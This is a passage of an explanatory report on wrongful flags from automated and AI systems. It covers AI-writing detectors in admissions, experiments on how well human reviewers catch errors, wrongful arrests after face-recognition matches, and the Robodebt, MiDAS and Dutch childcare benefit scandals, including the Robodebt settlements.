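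The lawsuit had some effect before the judges ruled. Big Brother Watch says the Met reviewed its policy after the claim began and dropped "victims" and "associates" of wanted people from the groups it could put on a watchlist. Thompson intends to appeal, and in June 2026 his supporters were still raising money for the appeal. Crowdfunder's *STOP mass facial recognition surveillance* showed £88,851 in donations to the wider campaign. The Met's policy stands unless a higher court overturns the ruling.

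The same fundraising page describes a teenager, called Sara to protect her identity, whom a shop's face recognition system wrongly identified. Staff searched her, made her leave and told her she was banned from other shops using the technology. The shop later admitted the mistake. She had no way to settle the matter before the penalty began, and a private retailer has no public policy like the one the High Court examined.

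### Students accused by AI-writing detectors

Thompson had a passport, but a university student wrongly accused of submitting AI-written work usually has no evidence as conclusive. The accusation often starts with a detector, a program that estimates from a text's style whether a person or an AI wrote it. In a plagiarism case, the accuser can produce the copied source, and the student can dispute the resemblance. A detector produces a label and a confidence level, which the student cannot check against anything.

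The detectors can be very accurate. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector, GPTZero, on the essays of 7,462 applicants to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025. Essays from the first three admissions cycles were almost certainly written by people, because ChatGPT came out only a day before the deadline for the third. GPTZero labelled virtually none of them as AI-written. It also made no more errors with international applicants than with others, a problem reported in earlier research on detectors. The researchers counted only high-confidence labels, so a university that acted on weaker ones would make more mistakes.

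By 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that the detector labelled as mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade AI writing. False flags can outnumber correct ones when the target is rare, but AI-written essays are so common here that almost every flag is correct. Suppose a university checks 20,000 essays, half of them AI-written, with a detector that has 80% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 8,000 AI-written essays and 10 honest ones, so 99.9% of its flags would be correct.

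The detector's accuracy makes things worse for the 10 honest students. A disciplinary panel that upheld every accusation would be right 99.9% of the time, so it has little reason to listen closely. The odds against each honest student are 800 to 1. Suppose one of them produces a convincing history of drafts, and that honest students are 20 times as likely as cheats to have one. The odds fall to 40 to 1, so guilt is still 98% likely. If the student then defends the essay well in an interview, and this is also 20 times as likely for an honest student, the odds fall to 2 to 1. The student would still lose before a panel that decides on the balance of probabilities, and would win only if the panel required something like Blackstone's 91%.

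The panel's reasoning would be defensible, since on these assumptions two out of three students with the same evidence did cheat. Better procedure alone can't protect the one who didn't. A university can reduce the harm with a milder penalty, such as a supervised rewrite instead of expulsion. It can also create the missing proof in advance by asking all students to write in software that saves every draft, which slightly reduces everyone's privacy but gives honest students more evidence to show. An academic who rereads the essay adds little, because admissions officers in the study were much worse than the detector at telling the two kinds of writing apart.

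The risk of a wrongful flag grows with each screening. If errors are independent, an honest student who submits 40 essays during a degree has about a 4% chance of at least one wrongful flag at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a 33% chance at 1%. If the errors instead occur because the student's natural style resembles a machine's, a panel could easily take a second flag as confirmation of the first.

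Institutions that don't use detectors can still penalize people for suspected AI use. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied ran none, but each AI-written essay was still associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjustment for other differences. In an experiment, its staff gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for essay quality and a detector's result. Someone whose own writing sounds like a machine's can lose marks this way without receiving a notice they could appeal.

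## When human reviewers catch wrongful flags

An operator that rechecks every flag can correct far more mistakes than one that waits for appeals, but only if its reviewers can recognise a wrongful flag. Many laws are written on the assumption that they can. Researchers have tested this on teachers, radiologists, bank staff and child protection workers, mostly with discouraging results. Reviewers did best when they had evidence the machine did not have.

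### The reviewer as a second test

Human review works as a second test on the people a system has flagged. Two rates describe it: the share of wrongful flags that reviewers reverse, and the share of correct flags that they reverse by mistake. An operator that quotes only the share of wrongful flags reversed can mislead, because a reviewer who reversed everything would score 100%. The two rates combine through Bayes' rule:

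odds after review = odds before it × (share of correct flags kept ÷ share of wrongful flags kept)

Suppose a system issues 10,000 flags, of which 2,000 are correct. Four imaginary reviewers would leave the operator with very different results.

| Reviewer | Wrongful flags reversed | Correct flags reversed | Wrongful flags left | Correct flags left | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
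| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Reverses 30% at random | 30% | 30% | 5,600 | 1,400 | 20% |
| Rereads the machine's evidence | 30% | 15% | 5,600 | 1,700 | 23% |
| Checks new evidence | 90% | 5% | 800 | 1,900 | 70% |

A reviewer who clears flags at random spares 2,400 innocent people and may look diligent in a monthly report, but the remaining flags are no more reliable than before.

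Reviewers add little by rereading the evidence the program used. A reviewer who sees only the score can do no better than drop the lowest-scoring flags, which the operator could do by raising the threshold. A reviewer who also sees the records behind the score may interpret them better than the program did, for example by noticing that two entries refer to the same job. But errors and gaps in the records mislead the reviewer too. Robodebt used a fixed rule rather than AI, but anyone who rechecked one of its notices against the same averaged income would have arrived at the same false debt.

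People who check face matches by eye may also be unable to correct the software's errors, because the software is often more accurate than people and makes its errors on hard cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI help.

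### The hours that 10,000 flags need

Reviewing 10,000 flags at 2 minutes each takes 333 hours, about nine weeks' work for one person. At 30 minutes each, it takes 5,000 hours, or a year's work for about three people. If reviewers cost £25 an hour, the operator pays about £8,300 for the quick review and £125,000 for the slow one.

Suppose the operator is the imaginary benefit agency whose wrongful flags each cost a claimant £480. The extra £116,700 would be worth spending if the longer review spared another 243 of the 8,000 innocent claimants, or about 3% of them. But the agency would pay for the reviewers, while each spared claimant would save the £480, so the two-minute review would be better for the agency's own budget.

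Half an hour of review per flag is sometimes feasible. British police face searches returned at least one possible match about 216,000 times in the year to March 2026. Spending 30 minutes on each of these searches would occupy about 67 full-time staff across all the forces.

What a reviewer checks matters more than how long the review takes. Looking up a payroll record may take only a couple of minutes, but it adds new evidence. That is why HMRC's child benefit checks suffered so much when it moved this step to the end. Rereading the same flight bookings for half an hour would not have made up for the delay.

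### Experiments on reviewers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to check a mark that was deliberately wrong. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some exercises had four right answers and deserved 8, while others had one and deserved 2. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to be told that the proposed mark came from a colleague or from an AI system, then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the correct one.

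| Proposed mark of 5 | Average error left, "colleague" | Average error left, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (work deserved 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (work deserved 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers left a 22% larger error if they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. This figure adjusts for differences between the teachers; the raw gap was about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers therefore deferred more to the AI when doing so harmed the student, whose position is like that of a wrongly flagged person. A colleague's marks also influenced teachers strongly. Even with the answer key in front of them, teachers ended up 1.4 points out on average, nearly half of the original three-point error.

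The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues warn that the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap. They suggest that teachers see a harsh AI as competent, but they asked teachers for their opinions of the AI only after the marking, and on the whole teachers rated it less favourably than a colleague. Real marking is also harder than the marking in this study, because teachers aren't given a list of the right answers.

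A reviewer's politics can matter too. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments modelled on welfare decisions, in which 5,798 people each made 20 choices about financial support for locals and immigrants. The reviewers did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors and sometimes added to them, and their political preferences shaped the kind of error they made. Rewarding accuracy or giving clearer instructions reduced their mistakes, but they still made more than the algorithm did. Two reviewers with the same error rate may therefore be wrong about different claimants, so whether a wrongful flag is caught could depend on who reviews it.

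A European Commission experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany found something similar in hiring and lending. The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, and the EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow a biased AI as a fair one. Gaudeul, one of the Commission's researchers, adds that they overrode fair advice to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Human review can add bias to a system that had little.

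Human reviewers may miss even the biggest mistakes. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people made predictions using a recommendation from an algorithm or another participant. They followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely than the other participants', and were less likely to intervene when the algorithm was least accurate. Their adjustments made the final estimates worse, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024). These participants were not experts, but expertise may not help much. In an experiment that DHInsights describes, doctors did no better than lay people at noticing that an AI had misclassified patients, even with contrary evidence in front of them.

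### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County's child neglect screening. The fault fed wrong values into some of the risk scores that help call screeners decide which reports to investigate, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen and the decisions they had made up to the end of 2017.

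Staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case labeled "mandatory." They investigated 66% of all cases with this label but only 57% of those labeled by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels.

Staff overrode many correct labels as well as wrong ones. They investigated about 71% of the cases that deserved the label, whether or not the screen showed it. On these figures, staff kept correct labels about 1.25 times as often as wrong ones, so review improved the odds that a label was right by only about a quarter. Not all of the overrides were mistakes, because staff also had to consider things the score left out, such as what the caller had said and whether the family had recently been investigated.

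The screeners were much better at finding children whom the tool had scored too low than at clearing families whom it had scored too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. There was no such clear pattern for overstated scores, except at the top of the scale.

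De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had details from the call that the score did not include, could look up the correct values in the county's records, and had learned to do the work before the tool existed. It is an open question whether people who start the job with a score on the screen would do as well.

Newer evidence from street policing also suggests that reviewers do better with independent evidence. Of the Metropolitan Police's ten false camera alerts, officers dismissed four without stopping anyone and the other six after a short conversation. Officers can ask a passer-by for a name or a bank card, which gives them information the camera doesn't capture. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and nobody has published how many correct alerts officers dismissed.

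### What makes reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, when they act on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. Experts can make both kinds of error. In a 2023 study cited in the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

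People can also have the opposite habit, algorithm aversion, and ignore a machine's good advice after seeing it make mistakes. The radiologists who underweighted AI predictions behaved a little like this. An operator cannot tell in advance which tendency will be stronger among its own reviewers.

When errors are rare, reviewers are more likely to approve flags automatically. A reviewer who approved every one of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts would be right 99.5% of the time, and one who checked each alert carefully would seldom find a mistake. When most flags are wrong, reviewers get plenty of practice at finding mistakes, but they may also start dismissing real cases out of habit.

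People rely more on automated systems when they are short of time or the task is complicated, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. Urgent alerts can leave almost no time for a check. In 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched a student at a Baltimore County high school after an AI security system flagged an empty crisp packet as a possible gun.

Reviewers may also fear blame for releasing a guilty person more than for holding an innocent one. Under the expected-cost rule, a reviewer who thinks a wrong release would be 19 times as bad for their career as wrongly upholding a flag would uphold any flag with more than a 5% chance of being right. The EDPS notes that staff may leave a machine's decision in place for fear of the consequences if it later proves correct. Holding reviewers answerable for their judgement can help, since one study found that social accountability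 reduced automation bias.

Fear of blame does not always determine what reviewers decide. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

### Arrests after a face match

When US police run a face search, software compares a picture of a suspect with everyone in a database and returns people who look similar, and a detective reviews the result. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count 14 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. The ACLU has represented some of these people. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists gave a figure of at least nine.

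Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a bank fraud in which a woman had used a fake identity card. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* reports that their search tool, Clearview AI, which has billions of photographs from the internet, linked the picture on the card to Lipps. Even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured on the card, who might not be the person carrying it. West Fargo police did not have enough evidence to charge anyone, but they shared the result with police in neighbouring Fargo. Detectives there wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photographs of the suspect.

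A judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July. She said she had never been to North Dakota. Her lawyer found bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and car, according to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

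An investigator, a detective, a prosecutor's office and a judge all had a part in the case before the arrest, but reviewers who rely on the same file do not provide independent checks. Fargo's police chief said detectives had also taken steps "independent of AI". It is unclear what those steps were, and Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota.

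Not all of her time in jail was due to the match. She spent several months in Tennessee while authorities resolved alleged probation violations in an earlier, unrelated case, and Fargo police could not establish how much of the delay this caused. In September 2026 she sued the city and the detective for $10 million. Fargo's interim police chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that the initial investigation "could have been more complete", and the department has adopted a formal face recognition policy.

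In other cases, too, something outside the photograph pointed away from the person arrested.

| Person | Arrested | Evidence that pointed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | 2019 | DNA and fingerprint results, which police did not wait for |
| Kimberlee Williams | 2021 | Social media posts that placed her in Oklahoma, not Maryland |
| Porcha Woodruff | 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect on video was not |
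| Trevis Williams | 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps | 2025 | Bank records that placed her in Tennessee |

Kimberlee Williams's case shows how police can receive an automated flag without being told that software produced it. A bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the original case. Detectives compared the photographs, thought they looked similar and did no further checks. She spent six months in jail.

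A detective's visual comparison is weak evidence because the search picks out people who look like the suspect. A witness's identification is also weak when the matched photograph appears beside less similar faces, and Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to line-ups like this. Suppose 30% of possible matches are right, and a visual check keeps 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Only 34% of the remaining matches are right. If police instead check where the person was, and this keeps 99% of the right matches and 5% of the wrong ones, about 89% of the remaining matches are right.

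Some reviewers never see the evidence that would change their minds. Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over an arrest on a Jacksonville Beach warrant. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his case alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant did not tell the judge that the image was of poor quality, or that independent evidence from a number-plate search suggested Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the crime.

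In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against the detective who had identified him proceed. Osorio had gone to jail over a bad cheque, although he was not at the bank when someone presented it. Judge Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw good reason to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing.

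Rulings like this make it riskier for the detective who reviews a match to hold an innocent person, but they are not yet the norm. White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that a judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's suit. Detroit has nonetheless stopped its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has a similar law.

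The fourteen known wrongful arrests cannot show how often review fails. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it, and police forces do not routinely publish how many matches their detectives reject. Wrongful arrests also tend to come to light only when the person has an alibi and a lawyer who can find it.

### Green's argument and the supervisor's conditions

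Requiring a human reviewer may do harm if the reviewer doesn't reliably catch errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. As a result, Green says, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the front-line employee who approved a decision when something goes wrong.

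Michigan's MiDAS, which worked by fixed rules, issued mostly false fraud findings. A ban on solely automated decisions might have allowed this to continue if a clerk had approved each finding after even a brief look.

Green would keep the reviewers but require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the system. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, but approval in advance cannot correct an individual wrongful flag, and evidence from one office may not hold in another. Policymakers have not followed the advice so far. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

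The EDPS accepts much of the criticism. It says that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, but it treats this as a design fault that operators can fix. Reviewers need time to react, the authority to overrule the system and enough knowledge to feel able to do so. The system should show how confident it is, give a clear rationale, and pass a person any unclear case, such as a benefit claim in which the income records conflict with what the claimant declared. If staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, the operator should treat the system as though it decided alone.

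That last condition partly addresses Green's objection, because an operator that followed it could not use a nominal reviewer to escape the safeguards for automated decisions, but the EDPS offers it as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. Authority is the easiest condition to neglect. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to adjust students' grades, and about 40% of them received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an outside advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the formula was used.

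The evidence for showing reviewers a rationale is weaker. The Allegheny screeners saw only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought displaying the data behind it might have helped staff spot the fault, or might have persuaded them not to look at the original records. Green and the EDPS differ mainly over who has to show that review works, and when, but both positions require someone to measure it.

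### Testing a review process

An operator can check whether its own reviewers catch wrongful flags by testing five conditions:

1. Reviewers reverse most of the wrongful flags that the operator plants among real ones. If they reverse 160 of 200 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 74% and 85%. Planted errors are likely to be easier than average, because somebody has already found them, so the result is an upper estimate.
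2. They uphold most of the correct flags that the operator plants in the same way. Without this test, a reviewer who reverses everything would pass.
3. They reverse the same case equally often whether or not they can see the machine's verdict. A lower rate when the verdict is visible measures automation bias directly.
4. They consult at least one source that the system did not use, and the file records what they found.
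5. Both rates hold up across groups of flagged people, across reviewers and at the end of a busy shift.

How accurate reviewers need to be depends on the consequences of a flag. If 20% of flags are correct and the operator wants 90% of penalties to fall on the right people, reviewers who uphold 95% of the correct flags must reverse more than 97% of the wrongful ones.

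## How system-wide errors come to light and who pays for them

Reviewers and appeal panels check one flag at a time, and their decisions change only the flagged person's case. If the system's method is unsound, every flag made the same way is in doubt, but an operator can lose thousands of individual cases without anyone forcing it to check the method.

### How a faulty system survives its appeals

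When few of the wrongly flagged people appeal, most errors stand even if every appeal succeeds. A tribunal's ruling usually settles only the case before it. An agency that loses can accept the result instead of appealing to a higher court, whose judgment might apply to everyone affected.

A random sample of flags would expose a faulty system quickly, because it would include people who never appealed. Auditors who reviewed fraud findings from Michigan's MiDAS system found that 93% were wrong. If investigators had spent half an hour on each of 30 findings chosen at random, they would probably have found about 28 errors in 15 hours, enough to put the true error rate between roughly 79% and 98%. When the rule itself is wrong, one well-reasoned ruling can be enough to show it, since the same reasoning applies to every flag the rule produced.

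### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a fixed rule rather than AI, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It compared the income people reported while on benefits with a fortnightly average of their yearly income from tax records.

Suppose a claimant earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she was earning nothing. The benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

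| | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging income over the year works for people with steady earnings. But most people claim benefits when they are earning little, so their average for the year tends to be higher than their income while on benefits, and the errors mostly go against them. Claimants also had to explain the discrepancy, and the government treated failure to do so as proof of the debt.

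The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under Robodebt. It collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each, partly by taking money from their tax refunds and bank accounts. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

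In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be lawful because the law required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing stating that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later left out the warning, did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to obtain documents, found that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the advice had changed. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

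Tribunal members hearing benefit appeals rejected averaging in many decisions, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission concluded that by the start of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, responded to bad publicity by using information about benefit recipients in the media, which the Commission called an abuse of power. It also found that an Ombudsman's report on the scheme was the product of deception involving the Department of Social Services. The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month claimants began a class action on behalf of everyone affected.

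### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment system, which seems to have used fixed rules rather than machine learning, made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Gilman explains that it spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks. Someone who truthfully reported a week without pay could therefore look like a fraudster.

MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many accounts were dormant because the system was searching up to six years back, and the agency sent no email or letter telling people to look. It treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. Most of the accused learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal limit had passed, and the agency left more than 90% of helpline calls unanswered. Meanwhile, the penalties it collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year, which would have looked like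 success in its financial accounts.

The few cases that reached a judge showed how weak the findings were. One judge wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Agency managers complained about such judges to a senior official in the hearings system, who put pressure on the judges. Gilman thinks the rulings had given the agency ample warning by 2014. The agency stopped issuing automated findings in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press. The audit that put the error rate at 93% came a year later.

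### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch system was the only one of the three with machine-learning elements. The tax authority, which pays a benefit towards childcare costs, began using it in 2013 to look for fraud. The system treated low income and dual nationality as signs of risk, and people of foreign descent were about 3.5 times as likely as others to be singled out for suspected fraud. The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents and demanded that they repay benefits, often thousands of euros. Parents had to prove their innocence without being able to find out what they had supposedly done wrong.

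After the system flagged a family, officials and the law caused much of the harm. The Dutch tax authority read the law to mean that a small error, such as a missing signature, could cost parents their whole benefit for the year. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld that reading until October 2019. Australian and Michigan claimants who appealed often won, but Dutch parents generally lost, so their appeals gave no warning of a system-wide problem.

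In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, MPs and parents' lawyers then worked to uncover the wider pattern, while officials hid information and misled Parliament. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. By then, the Dutch authorities had taken more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care, though it is hard to tell how many of those removals their parents' debts caused.

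### What exposed the faults, and what delayed it

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | No | Apparently not | In part |
| Began | July 2015 | October 2013 | 2013 |
| Early warning to officials | Late 2014, from their own lawyers | By 2014, from judges | March 2017, from their own lawyer |
| Turning point | Scheme ended, November 2019 | Automated findings ended, August 2015 | Parliamentary report, December 2020 |
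| Delay after the warning | About five years | About a year | Almost four years |

In all three cases, officials soon learned from lawyers, judges or an ombudsman what was wrong, but none of these people could make them stop. Palmen could only advise her superiors, Australian tribunal members decided one case at a time, and Australia's Ombudsman relied on departments to be truthful. An auditor in Michigan measured the damage after it had ended. Lawsuits on behalf of everyone affected did more, because they put the method itself before a court and exposed the operator to the full cost. Journalists showed the people affected that they shared the same problem, which helped lawyers and politicians to act.

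Michigan probably stopped sooner because the federal government could put pressure on it. The Australian and Dutch schemes were national, so no higher government had similar leverage. Expected savings gave officials a reason to continue. The Australian package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching, and officials who admitted the fault would have had to give up those savings.

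Three scandals can't show how long faults usually last, because errors that an operator quietly fixes within a week, or that nobody discovers, attract no inquiry. HMRC ran its child benefit checks for less than three months before journalists' reports and a surge of calls from parents led it to stop opening enquiries.

### Audits and public registers

Routine oversight is supposed to find faults before they become scandals. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, audits how police use facial recognition. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*, reports that the ICO's audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part.

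These audits focus on compliance with data protection law, including training, records and senior oversight. Such controls can prevent errors, but an auditor who finds them in order still doesn't know how many flags are wrong. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) cites research in which 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating the technology, compared with 35% for officer training and 33% for safeguards against bias. To measure accuracy reliably, auditors would have to follow a random sample of matches to their outcomes and test the software on people whose identity they know.

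Police can present an audit as broader approval than it is. After the ICO audited the South Wales and Gwent forces, a chief superintendent said the level of scrutiny put them in a stronger position to show that their use of the technology was "fair, legitimate, ethical and proportionate". Computer Weekly reported criticism that the ICO's published summary lacked detail, which made this claim hard for outsiders to judge. Police can present court rulings in the same way. Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* describes April's judgment, which was about the policy's wording, as recognising "clear, precise and effective safeguards".

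Operators often know about a problem before their regulator does. Essex Police paused its live cameras after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, before the ICO's audit. Police chiefs knew about the racial bias in their database searches more than a year before the ICO did. A duty to report known accuracy problems to the regulator within days would have shortened that gap more than another audit would.

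Public algorithm registers are online lists in which government bodies describe the systems they use. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, its welfare screening model, described the data and the staff checks, but the detailed error rates by nationality came from journalists. An entry mostly reflects what the operator knows and chooses to publish, and the operator may be wrong or dishonest. The Australian government could have described Robodebt as a comparison of tax records with reported income to recover overpayments, which sounds harmless. A register limited to AI would not have included the scheme.

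Registers are still useful to lawyers and reporters, who cannot request documents about a system they have never heard of. Registers would reveal more faults if each entry had to give the share of randomly checked flags that were wrong, the number of appeals, and the reasons people won them.

### Where the Robodebt money goes

The first Robodebt settlement, for A$112 million, came in 2021. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reports that this sum included legal costs and came on top of refunds of the A$751 million the government had collected. Divided among the 381,000 people who had paid, the settlement comes to less than A$300 each. The claimants did not yet have the documents showing what officials had known. The Royal Commission made these public by July 2023, and in 2024 two claimants asked to reopen the case to allege misfeasance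 in public office, which requires an official to have acted unlawfully, either knowingly or with reckless indifference, and to have known of or disregarded the likely harm.

The parties agreed to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million in 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. A litigation funder, Omni Bridgeway, had paid for part of the case in return for a share of the proceeds. It asked for A$71.25 million, or 15% of the A$475 million set aside for compensation, and Justice Beach allowed it A$35 million.

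| Payment by the government | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds of collected debts | A$751m | People who had paid |
| First settlement | A$112m | People who had paid, and their lawyers |
| Second settlement, compensation | about A$440m | Eligible claimants who registered |
| Second settlement, commission | A$35m | Omni Bridgeway |
| Second settlement, legal costs | A$13.5m | Gordon Legal, the claimants' law firm |
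| Second settlement, administration | up to A$60m | Gordon Legal, for running the payments |

The two settlements will cost taxpayers up to A$660.5 million. The A$1.763 billion in debts that the government gave up is not a further cost, because it never had a right to that money. Neither are the refunds, which returned money that belonged to the claimants. Instead of saving A$1.7 billion, the government has had to return everything it unlawfully collected and pay hundreds of millions more. The victims are taxpayers too, so they are paying a small part of their own compensation.

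Under the Robodebt settlement, people who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving harm. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$20,000 for distress and up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became psychiatrically ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

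Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individual ones to begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The government has promised to exempt the money from tax and benefit income tests, through which it could otherwise have taken back some of the compensation (Department of Social Services, *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*).

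Many people will receive nothing from the second settlement. About 116,000 people, or 34% of the class, had registered when Beach considered the case, and SBS, an Australian broadcaster, puts the figure at about 125,000. More than 200,000 did not register and, unless they opted out, can no longer sue over the same claims. Beach accepted that many of those affected might struggle with any official process. The settlement also excludes people who received a notice but whose debt the government calculated from income details they supplied themselves.

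One objector told the court that people in severe hardship often could not see a doctor or keep records, so requiring proof of harm would shut out those who suffered most. Beach replied that the administrator would take a sensible approach to missing documents. The fixed payments help people who repaid a debt because they don't require evidence of harm, but A$1,750 is little for someone who became seriously ill and cannot prove why.

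Any compensation left over goes back to the government. Beach had evidence that, even with a 15% commission, the fund would cover every fixed payment and nearly all of the individual claims. Some of the A$36.25 million cut from the commission may therefore go to the government rather than the claimants.

### The price of bringing the case

The dispute over Omni Bridgeway's commission affects whether anyone will pay to expose faulty systems in future cases. The funder spent about A$6.7 million on legal fees and insurance. It was asking for more than ten times that amount, while A$35 million is about five times. Beach thought 15% excessive because the funder had committed its money in stages, the case settled early, and much of the spending came after the parties reached a deal.

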